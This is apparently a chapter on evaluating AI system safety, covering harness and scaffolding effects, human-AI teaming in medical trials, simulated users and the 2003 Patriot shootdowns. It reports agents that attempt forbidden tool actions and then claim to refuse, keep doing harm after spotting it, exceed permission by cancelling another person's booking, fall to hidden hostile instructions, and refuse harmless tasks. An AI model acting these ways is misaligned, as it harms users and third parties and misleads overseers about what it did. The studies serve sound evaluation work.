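The X-62A is one of a kind, and results from it may not carry over fully to the aircraft the Air Force uses every day. On 16 July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A kit added to the aircraft connects the AI to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, notes that this first flight came two years after work on the modifications began. VENOM is the project to convert a group of F-16s.

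Because the core software stays the same, engineers don't have to retest it, but they still have to test how the kit and the jet work together. The announcement gave no results on how well the AI flew or how often the pilot took back control. DARPA plans to use the converted jets to test several agents for combat beyond visual range, first in single aircraft and later in groups. Valpiani, by then a DARPA programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well AI will perform in such combat and how far anyone can trust it.

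## How do the software and tools around a language model change its measured safety?

On its own, a language model takes in text, and often images, and returns text. Developers turn it into a product by adding software around it. Suppose a shop builds a customer-service assistant on a model. Each layer that the shop adds could make the assistant safer or less safe:

| Layer | What it adds | How it could help | How it could hurt |
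|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Standing orders from the developer | "Confirm the customer's identity first" | "Finish every request without asking questions" |
| Retrieval | Documents or web pages looked up for each question | Supplies the real refund policy | Supplies last year's policy |
| Filters | Separate checks on what goes in and out | Removes a card number from a reply | Removes a safety warning because it mentions an injury |
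| Memory | Notes from earlier conversations | Records that the shop has already paid a refund | Keeps a customer's false claim as a fact |
| Tools | Functions that look things up or take actions | Checks the order instead of guessing | Pays the wrong person |
| Harness | The code that supplies the instructions, memory and tools and carries out the model's actions | Waits for a manager's approval above £100 | Repeats a payment because the confirmation came late |

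Many researchers call the harness a *scaffold*.

### ChatGPT's web page and its programming interface

Researchers usually run safety benchmarks through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets a developer's code send text to a model directly. Most people use a chat page, where the company adds its own instructions, moderation and other features. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, an audit by Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (August 2026), compared the two for ChatGPT, using GPT-5.3 Instant, which was the default model for logged-out users at the time, and the API version of the same model.

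The researchers drew 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, which covers seven areas of safety. In one BBQ question, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a taxi, and the model is asked which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The researchers asked each question on the page and through the API, three times with web search on and three times with it off in each case, and collected 4,812 answers.

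| Test | Web search | Correct through the API | Correct on the chat page |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ | On | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench | On | 80.6% | 84.4% |

The gaps between page and API were small, and neither of the BBQ gaps was statistically significant. Search made more difference, lowering every score. On SafetyBench, it lowered the API's score by 7.9 points but the page's by only 1.5, which reversed their order.

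The page and the API can also give different answers even when their averages are similar. On SafetyBench without search, an answer from the page disagreed with one from the API in 10.3% of pairs. Some of this disagreement is chance, since two API answers to the same question disagreed in 4.3% of pairs and two page answers in 8.2%. With search on, only about 4% of the web pages cited for a question appeared in both the page's answers and the API's.

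Encarnación and colleagues argue that a refusal is useless as a safeguard if it disappears when the user asks again. That is reasonable, but the audit recorded only six refusals, too few to establish how often this happens. It also covered only one model in one week, with multiple-choice questions. The page differs from the API in several layers, so the audit can't show which layer caused the differences.

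### Changing one layer at a time

The developer's instructions can have a large effect on how safely a model uses tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models tools that could reach sensitive data in simulated workplaces and asked the models to misuse them. They varied only a short passage at the end of the developer's instructions. GPT-5.2 avoided every forbidden action in 31% of trials without the passage, 73% with a passage telling it to check that each action was authorised, and 16% with a passage encouraging tool use. The corresponding figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 80%, 95% and 74%.

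Much of Claude's lead came from trials in which it used no tools, which made up 74% of its trials without the extra passage. In trials where a model used at least one tool, all six models avoided forbidden actions only 11% to 24% of the time. A safety score therefore needs to be reported with a score for useful work, because otherwise an assistant that never acts will rank first.

Retrieval can weaken a model's refusals. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that models refused less often on four benchmarks of bias and harmful requests once they could look things up, and that safety instructions only partly reversed this. But a retrieval tool can prevent errors too. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that returns no results when it has nothing relevant. On questions with no answer in the search material, three agents, one of them using Claude Haiku 4.5, reported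 that there was no answer 83.7% of the time, up from 24.4% with an ordinary search tool. For the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the tool raised the figure only from 1.4% to 3.2%, while a written instruction raised it to 17.3%. A developer who relied on the search tool and then upgraded from Haiku to Opus would probably lose most of the protection.

Filters can stop one kind of failure while allowing another. In *Enmo Safety* (2026), a protective layer around Claude Haiku 4.5 cut the success rate of hostile instructions hidden in material the model read from 8% to zero, but the rate of harmful answers to direct requests rose from zero to 2.7%. The combined rate of unsafe results was 1.8% with or without the layer. Each benchmark had only 25 items, so these results could all be due to chance.

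Cartagena and Teixeira had clearer results with rules that block forbidden actions. In trials without the extra passage, the rules cut leaks of personal data by between 6 and 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden actions about as often as before, so the protection lasts only as long as the rules are in place.

Most benchmarks start each question afresh, so they don't measure how memory affects safety. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers filled agents' histories with refusals and then gave them legitimate tasks. Llama-3.1-8B refused none with an empty history but 14.8% after 20 refusals, while one of the Qwen models stayed below 1%. *HarnessSafe* (2026) compares seven coding products and other agents on hazards that persist between sessions. OpenAI's Codex came first overall and did best on hazards in memory, but worst on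 hazards in *skills*, the stored instructions that an agent reuses.

### From refusing in chat to acting with tools

A model with tools can do harm itself instead of only describing it. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 harmful requests in two versions, one for a chatbot and one for an agent that operates a web browser. The chat version might ask for a fraudulent email, and the browser version would ask the agent to write and send it. With no tricks in the prompts, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent.

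That model is now old, and later results vary widely. *SafeArena* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of harmful tasks as a web agent, while Qwen-2-VL-72B refused hardly any.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same harmful requests while changing the setting in stages, to find the point at which refusals disappear. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of requests in plain chat and 96% when its instructions described it as an agent. When the researchers also gave it tools but told it to reply in words, it refused 55%. When they told it to act, it refused 10%. All eight models refused less often with tools than in chat. The smallest drop was from 93.5% to 78%, for Gemma-4-12B.

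The researchers could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the models' internal activity. The models apparently detected the harm but needed a stronger signal before they refused. The rates are not strictly comparable, because another model judged the chat replies while a program checked for forbidden tool calls. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the drop might differ in products that leave it on.

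An agent's replies don't reliably show what it did. Cartagena and Teixeira recorded 219 cases in which a model, despite safety instructions, attempted a forbidden action and then refused in its final message.

The gap between chat and tools is not inevitable. In the Enmo Safety tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out none of the harmful tasks taken from AgentHarm, the benchmark that Rodríguez and colleagues used. But without the protective layer it also refused 78% of AgentHarm's harmless tasks, so it may have been refusing most tasks of that type. Because the studies used different models and different tasks, their results don't show whether the gap has narrowed in general since 2024.

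### How much the harness matters

The harness can change how well a model performs. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's own harness. The six leading models were only 4.9 points apart in the standard harness. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, with models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. They add that an experiment varying both could prove them wrong.

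Later studies that varied both the model and the harness found the opposite, that the model mattered more. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports results for three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in success, the choice of model 2.7%, and the choice of harness 0.3%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares scores across many benchmarks and finds that the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses.

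The findings may differ partly because the researchers compared different harnesses. The three in SWE-Bench Pro V2 were general-purpose, whereas Claude Code comes from the developer of the model it helped. Small samples can also exaggerate the effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the harness moved one model's score by 27 percentage points, or four tasks out of 15. Repeating another test with nothing changed moved the score by two tasks.

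The effect also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely model rankings agree across harnesses, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the second estimate is very uncertain. Better models may depend less on the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coding scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses, while those of the later Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%.

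A model's safety can vary even when its ability does not. In *V3AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 212 coding jobs that each contained a hazard, such as an unsafe software package. They ran each job four times and counted it as harmful if a program could verify damage in any run. This is stricter than RoCKIn's scoring, which kept a robot's best run. To avoid rewarding models that couldn't do the work, they counted only jobs whose harmless version the model had completed all four times.

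GLM-5.3 did harm on 28.4% of jobs in a simple harness called Mini-SWE-agent and on 77.0% in Codex. In both harnesses, it completed 96.2% of the harmless versions of these jobs. Feng and colleagues point out that Codex includes instructions for models to keep going until the job is done. In some runs, a model identified the danger and the option of stopping but continued because of such instructions. This can't be the whole explanation, because for each of the other eight models tested in both harnesses, the harm rate differed by at most 5.2 percentage points. The combination of GLM-5.3 and Codex was unusually dangerous, and tests of GLM-5.3 in other harnesses, or of Codex with other models, would not have revealed this. The researchers had switched off the harnesses' approval steps, so ordinary users might see less harm.

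*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three harnesses, and analysed 60,112 answers. A harness that let the model use simple tools lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points on average, as did one that added a second model call to criticise the first answer. The third harness, which split each question into parts and combined the results, lowered it by 7.3 points. One cause was that the split often removed the multiple-choice options, so the calls that worked on the parts were answering a different kind of question.

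Even that average combines opposite effects. On questions that tempt a model to agree with the user, splitting the question lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

### Fifty actions and a way to undo them

A harness can also affect safety by letting an agent do more. Suppose each action has a 1% chance of a harmful error, independently of the others. As with parts in series,

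P(at least one harmful error in 50 actions) = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

The agent has more opportunities to do harm in a longer task, although it is no more likely to make a mistake at any single step than in a shorter one.

This probably explains some of GPT-5.4's results. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 completed more tasks in Codex than in OpenClaw, another harness, but scored lower on safety there because it took many more actions. *ClawsBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated office work. With the benchmark's optional guidance switched off, GPT-5.4's success rate was 29 points higher in Codex than in OpenClaw, and its rate of unsafe actions was 10 points higher. With the guidance on, the differences shrank to 6 and 3 points.

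If the errors instead all fell in one task out of 50, and half the actions in that task were harmful, the average error rate would still be 1% per action, but only about 2% of tasks would go wrong. A tester has to run whole tasks to find out which case applies.

Now suppose the harness checks each action afterwards and reverses the errors it finds. Let d be the share of errors that the check detects and u the share of those that the harness can undo. The chance of lasting harm becomes

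1 − (1 − 0.01 × (1 − d × u))⁵⁰

| Errors detected | Detected errors that the harness can undo | Chance of lasting harm in 50 actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39% |
| 90% | All | 5% |
| 90% | Half | 24% |
| All | Half | 22% |

If half the errors are permanent, even a perfect detector leaves a 22% chance of lasting harm. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount a case reported by ABC News in Australia. A man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent cancelled the booking of the person at the front of the queue. He immediately told it to undo this, but it couldn't restore the booking. Lu and Bengio attribute the incident partly to how the model pursued its goal and partly to the booking service, which did not check whether the agent had the right to cancel someone else's place.

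Permanent actions have to be checked beforehand. A check that blocks 90% of harmful errors in advance reduces the risk to 5%, whether or not the errors are reversible. But if it also stops 2% of harmless actions, it will interrupt a 50-action task about once on average, and people who see mostly false alarms may start approving everything.

### Singapore's procedure for testing applications

Because the layers interact, a developer has to test the finished product as well as the model. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has a *Starter Kit* for testing applications built on language models, and Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) sets out an adapted version. AISI is the country's AI safety institute. For the shop's assistant, the procedure would go roughly like this:

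1. Choose the risks that matter for this product. In a general chatbot, a made-up fact might concern history, but here it might be a refund policy that doesn't exist. Ask what each safeguard covers and what would happen if it failed.
2. Build a realistic copy of the product, with the same tools, filters and memory, but cut off from real customers and money.
3. Write test cases based on what customers actually ask, including both ordinary and hostile ones. Score the result and the steps that led to it, and compare what the assistant did with what it claimed to have done.
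4. Set the pass marks. Some failures, such as disclosing a customer's card details, might be unacceptable even once. For the rest, compare the product with its previous version, with human staff or with similar products.
5. Read the logs and test individual components to locate the cause of each failure. Fix it, test again, and keep monitoring after release.

Comparing a model's actions with its claims would expose cases in which it attempts the forbidden action and then refuses in words. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to reach the product the same way its users do, and gives an API as an example. But the ChatGPT audit found different results on the chat page and through the API, so if the shop's customers use a chat page, the tester should too.

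For practical cases, Singapore AISI refers evaluators to the country's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which applied these principles to real products. It gives none of the pilot's results but does describe the practical difficulties. Good test data is harder to produce than it looks, and language models used as graders can be inconsistent and share the biases of the product they grade. Testers of some products in regulated industries must also work on the owner's premises. Even a careful test of one application is hard to compare with a test of another.

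### The case for testing the model once

Tests of the model alone are easier to compare. More importantly, they can find faults that can appear in every product using the model, and there may be thousands of these. Finding a fault once takes much less work than leaving each developer to discover it, and many small developers would never look.

Some faults appear in every harness tested. Qwen3.5-4B did harm on 89% to 98% of the counted jobs in each of the five harnesses that Feng and colleagues tried, so a test in any one of them would have been enough to reject it. In Gringras's experiment, the choice of harness explained only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. These figures suggest that an evaluator who can add only one or the other would learn more from a second benchmark than from a second harness.

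But the 0.5% is an average over three harnesses, and two of them had almost no effect. A developer who uses the harness that splits questions would get about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. A model's good score is therefore weaker evidence about a product than a bad score. Similarly, large errors on recordings were a better guide to how a steering network would drive than small errors were.

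It makes sense for the model's developer to look for faults that would appear in most products, and for each product's developer to test the layers it has added. Product developers need to repeat their tests whenever the model changes, even if the new model scores better on its own. The search tool that made Haiku 4.5 admit ignorance had almost no effect on Opus 5.5, and a product developer who checked only the new model's benchmark scores would not find that out.

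## How do the people using a system change its results?

The user is the last layer around a language model and decides what to tell it and what to do with its reply. A capable model and a capable person can still do badly together. Medicine has the best evidence of this because medical researchers run controlled trials and often test the model alone on the same cases.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

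In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios about falling ill at home. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

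The Oxford-led team randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Each group supplied 600 answers.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
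| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose an action about as well and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a condition correctly.

Information got lost both during the conversations and when users chose among the models' suggestions. In conversation with users, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because users left things out. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so they did little better than someone picking from the suggestions at random.

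The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The models' exam scores did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20% on the scenario itself.

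The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's chatbots. A newer model that asks better questions might recover much of the information users leave out. Giving the model the full scenario would not test this, because it would have no missing details to ask about.

### Doctors with a language model

Even doctors, who know which symptoms matter and can judge a suggested diagnosis, can score lower when using a model than the model scores alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half the physicians used GPT-4, and half had only their usual reference sources. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. GPT-4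 alone scored 92%. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompt writing might help, since they had refined their own prompt before testing the model alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test any explanation for the gap.

Later trials found bigger gains. *From Tool to Teammate* responded to Goh's result by customising GPT-4 to collaborate with doctors on a diagnosis. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 doctors complex kidney cases. Doctors in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers.

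| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82% and 85%, in two ways of working | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The doctors and the model together did not beat the model alone in any of the three. Combinations sometimes beat both the people alone and the model alone, but this is uncommon. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which this happened less often than expected.

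In the kidney trial, the loss occurred when doctors didn't adopt GPT-5's correct suggestions. They corrected their answers in only 85 of the 178 cases where their first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Training doctors in AI beforehand may help. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a poorer country in which doctors took a course on AI first, then scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one.

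Written cases also tend to be hard, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The largest test on real patients left much less room. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan facilities treated 9,691 patients, about half of them with a language model's help. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other, which was not a significant difference. The assistance appeared safe, but failures were so rare that even a good assistant could not have prevented many.

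### The chance that both miss

A model that adds little to a doctor's average could still be valuable as a second check, if it catches what the doctor misses. Let p₁ be the person's miss rate, p₂ the machine's, and ρ the correlation between their misses. Then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This formula generalizes the earlier one, which applied only to two detectors with equal miss rates. If the person misses 10% of hazards and the machine misses 20%, the square root is 0.12.

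| Correlation | Both miss | Share of the person's misses that the machine catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 20% |
| 0.67 | 10% | None |

The machine's own score is the same in every row.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses this kind of reasoning to defend imperfect models. The LabSafety Bench paper, which tested whether models can spot laboratory hazards, judged current models unsafe because none scored above 70%. Radpour objects that this treats the model as the only safeguard. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and the model spots 70%, together they miss only 6%. For a tired researcher on a night shift who spots half, the model would cut misses from 50% to 15%.

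Radpour is right that 70% accuracy doesn't make a second check useless. But these figures hold only if the researcher's and the model's errors are independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, about 15% of hazards would get past both the rested researcher and the model, instead of 6%. That is not much better than the 20% the researcher misses alone.

The assumption that a person and an AI system make errors independently is sometimes realistic. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) compared a commercial AI system with one emergency physician on chest X-rays from 920 patients, using CT scans to establish the truth. Neither saw the other's answers. The AI missed 27% of findings and the physician missed 38%. Both missed the same 10.0%, close to the 10.3% expected if their errors were independent.

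If an alarm from either the physician or the AI counts, the two together find 90% of abnormalities, more than either finds alone. They also raise more false alarms, flagging 10% of the findings that were absent, compared with 7.5% for the physician alone and 3% for the AI alone. The physician had no clinical information about the patients and might have missed fewer abnormalities with it.

A person and a machine can make the same error even when the person hasn't seen the machine's answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 spoken consultations that 13 family doctors held with simulated patients. A diagnostic assistant ran in the background even when the doctor couldn't see it. When the hidden assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it 38.8% of the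 time. The researchers had picked difficult cases, and misleading symptoms can fool both doctor and assistant.

### When the person sees the machine's answer

The formula gives the whole system's miss rate only if the person acts on every correct alert and searches as carefully as before, and neither is safe to assume.

In the kidney trial, doctors made 48% of the corrections available to them. If the person who misses 10% of hazards accepted the same share of correct alerts from an independent machine, the system would miss about 6% of hazards, instead of the 2% it would miss if they accepted every correct alert. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a similar problem in a study of 227 radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but showing them its results did not improve their performance on average, because they gave those results too little weight.

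People can also rely too much on a machine, which researchers call *automation bias*. It includes following a wrong suggestion despite contrary evidence, and overlooking a problem because the machine didn't flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on reading mammograms in which a wrong suggestion cut inexperienced readers' accuracy from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy from 82% to 46%. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions without knowing that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The model helped them overall but also led them into errors.

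People are more willing to rely on an AI when it sounds confident. In an experiment called Rel-A.I., 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to use it or look the matter up. They relied on 83% to 90% of confident answers and 6% to 15% of tentative ones, depending on the subject, according to results reprinted in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026). Relying on confident wording is sensible if it tracks accuracy, but dangerous if the AI sounds equally sure when it is wrong.

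Adding a machine as a second check can make a system less safe if the person relies on it too much. Suppose the person who used to miss 10% starts to skim and now misses 30%. If the machine misses 20% and the correlation is 0.5, about 15% get past both, which is more than the person used to miss alone. The safety driver in Tempe, who was watching her phone, is an extreme case of over-reliance.

Not every study finds such deference. In the kidney trial, only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion, although the suggestion was probably correct for some of the 69. Cusacovich and colleagues found that agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 38.8% to 55.8% when doctors could see them, but the difference could be due to chance. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, doctors' notes were similar whether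 or not a chatbot had assessed the patient first. The researchers take this as strong evidence that doctors weren't copying the chatbot, but it is weaker than that because similar notes don't show what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong.

Radpour's case for an imperfect second check therefore holds where people keep looking for themselves, and the X-ray figures suggest the gain can then be large. Whether they do probably depends on the product. The doctors in the kidney trial had to answer before they saw the model's answer, which may explain both why so few were misled and why they ignored so many good suggestions. A tester can measure both effects by showing real users the machine's output and including cases where it is known to be wrong.

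### Can simulated users replace real ones?

Trials with people are slow. Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024 but did not publish until February 2026, after developers had released much better models. Many testers therefore have a second language model play the user.

Bean and colleagues also tested simulated users, in 300 conversations. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real ones. They also varied much less, choosing the right action either every time or never for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Real people were no more likely to do well in the scenarios where simulated users named the right conditions.

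In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers tended to be polite and give all their details at once. People sometimes got angry, and 29% of their messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic simulators. When the researchers told one simulator how real customers behave, it became less like them overall.

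The choice of simulator also affects the results. When Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, changed the model playing the customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, the same agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. When real Americans played the customer on a smaller set of tasks, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results also predicted the agent's success less accurately for the second group, so a developer relying on them could easily overlook the people its product serves worst.

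Simulating reliance itself is even harder. Wang and Hu asked language models to make the Rel-A.I. decisions, and even the closest model's decisions differed from people's by 22.5 percentage points on average. One model never relied on an answer, and another relied on most of the weakly worded ones. These were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and stronger ones might do better. For now, though, a tester can't use simulated users to estimate how often a person and a machine will both miss the same hazard.

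Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents cheaply, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. That seems sensible, as long as nobody rejects an agent on simulated failures alone. Seshadri and colleagues selected tasks that their agent had failed in all five attempts with a simulated customer. With real people, it completed 30.8% of them. Some of that difference may be luck, since tasks chosen because the agent failed them every time will tend to go better on the next attempt. Still, an agent that struggles with a simulated customer may be able to help a real one.

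## What makes a system of systems harder to test than a single platform?

A car maker that wants to know how a new detector works with the brakes can put both in a car and drive it round a test track. No single organisation can do this with the network of drones, radars and command posts in the earlier example, because an army, an air force and a civilian agency each own part of it. In 2009, American defence engineers listed their worries about systems of systems, and testing came top, according to *Test and Evaluation Issues for Systems of Systems* (Wilson, Wissink and colleagues, 2010).

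In *Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation Challenges*, Dahmann, Rebovich and colleagues (2010) explain why systems of systems are harder to test than single platforms, drawing on the experience of engineers who work on such systems for the US military. The paper mainly covers the acknowledged type, which has a central manager but separately owned parts.

### The classic difficulties

The manager of a system of systems has no authority over how the owners of the individual systems test them. When the network needs to improve, the owners usually agree on changes to individual systems, for example that the radars will report positions twice as often, and each owner then checks its own change. Every system can pass even if nobody has shown that the network improved, for example that a truck now appears on the shared display once instead of twice. Dahmann and colleagues say that specifying what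 the changes should achieve together "can be exceedingly difficult", partly because the whole often has only a broad goal. The US Ballistic Missile Defense System's goal, for instance, was to defend against enemy missiles of all ranges in all phases of flight, which testers can't mark as a pass or a fail until someone has turned it into numbers.

The owners also want different things, and some have no stake in the network. The army may want its drones to transmit rarely, to save power and stay hidden, while the network works best if they transmit constantly.

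Each owner updates its system when its own users need it, and often delivers changes made for the network together with unrelated ones. If new drone software is ready in March and new radar software in September, testing them together makes the army wait six months for the drone software. Owners dislike such delays, and dislike even more having to hold back a system that passed its own test because a joint test found a problem. Some programmes therefore set regular delivery dates, so a system that misses one date goes out on the next, perhaps three months later. But where safety depends on how the parts work together, large sections of the network may need a joint test before any one part goes into service.

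Bringing everything together can also be too expensive. Joint tests usually follow one or a few *mission threads*, which are chains of actions such as spotting a truck, passing on its position and sending somebody to it. There may never be a single decision on whether the whole is fit for use, because many parts are already in service and the rest join as they become ready. Systems also join and drop out during use, as when a drone runs low on power, a radio link fails or an ally arrives with its own radar. A particular set of systems may work together for the first time in an emergency.

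Car makers have milder versions of these problems. Their suppliers also make changes, but a car maker can refuse a part, freeze the design and test the finished car before selling any.

### Eight systems with three versions each

Suppose a network has eight systems, and three versions of each are in service because not every unit has installed the latest update. The number of possible configurations is

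3⁸ = 6,561

Eight systems with three possible states each can be combined in 6,561 ways, and testing one combination a day would take 18 years. Adding three kinds of weather, four states of the radio network and five opponent tactics would multiply the number of tests by 60, to 393,660. If any system might also be missing, each has four possible states, which gives 65,535 configurations with at least one system present, before accounting for weather, the network or tactics.

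These numbers overstate the work, because many versions differ in ways that don't affect the other systems, and test designers can cut the number sharply if they assume that failures involve only two or three factors at once. Testers also need to know only about configurations that will occur, but nobody can predict those for long. If each of the eight owners releases an update every 12 weeks, on its own timetable, the network changes about every ten days. If a joint test takes six weeks to prepare, the network will change about four times before the test begins.

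### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was highly automated, but it followed rules that engineers had written and did not learn from data. Its main job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But the units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one.

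The first shootdown happened on the night of 22 March, when a British Tornado had just begun its descent toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing both airmen.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Most of the parts had worked as their own tests required:

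| Part | What worked | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Classification software | It applied its criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world | The criteria were so broad that a descending Tornado met them |
| The Tornado's transponder, which identifies it as friendly | It passed a check before the engines started | It probably lost power later, without a warning in the cockpit |
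| The battery's equipment for questioning transponders | It worked in the encrypted mode | Nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler mode that all coalition aircraft also used |
| Battery crew | They followed the rules for self-defence | Their communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so they lacked a wide view of the airspace |
| Tornado crew | They followed the published route and height | The planners had not allowed for the positions of Patriot batteries |

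The inquiry concluded that an encrypted reply from the transponder would have prevented the shootdown. If the soldiers had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the mistake to the transponder and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The longer British list is more useful to a tester because it includes faults that repairing the transponder would not have fixed.

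Commanders then made a change that contributed to the second shootdown. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who led the service's later work on the incidents, explains that the commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system then could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready", which gave the commanders time for a second look.

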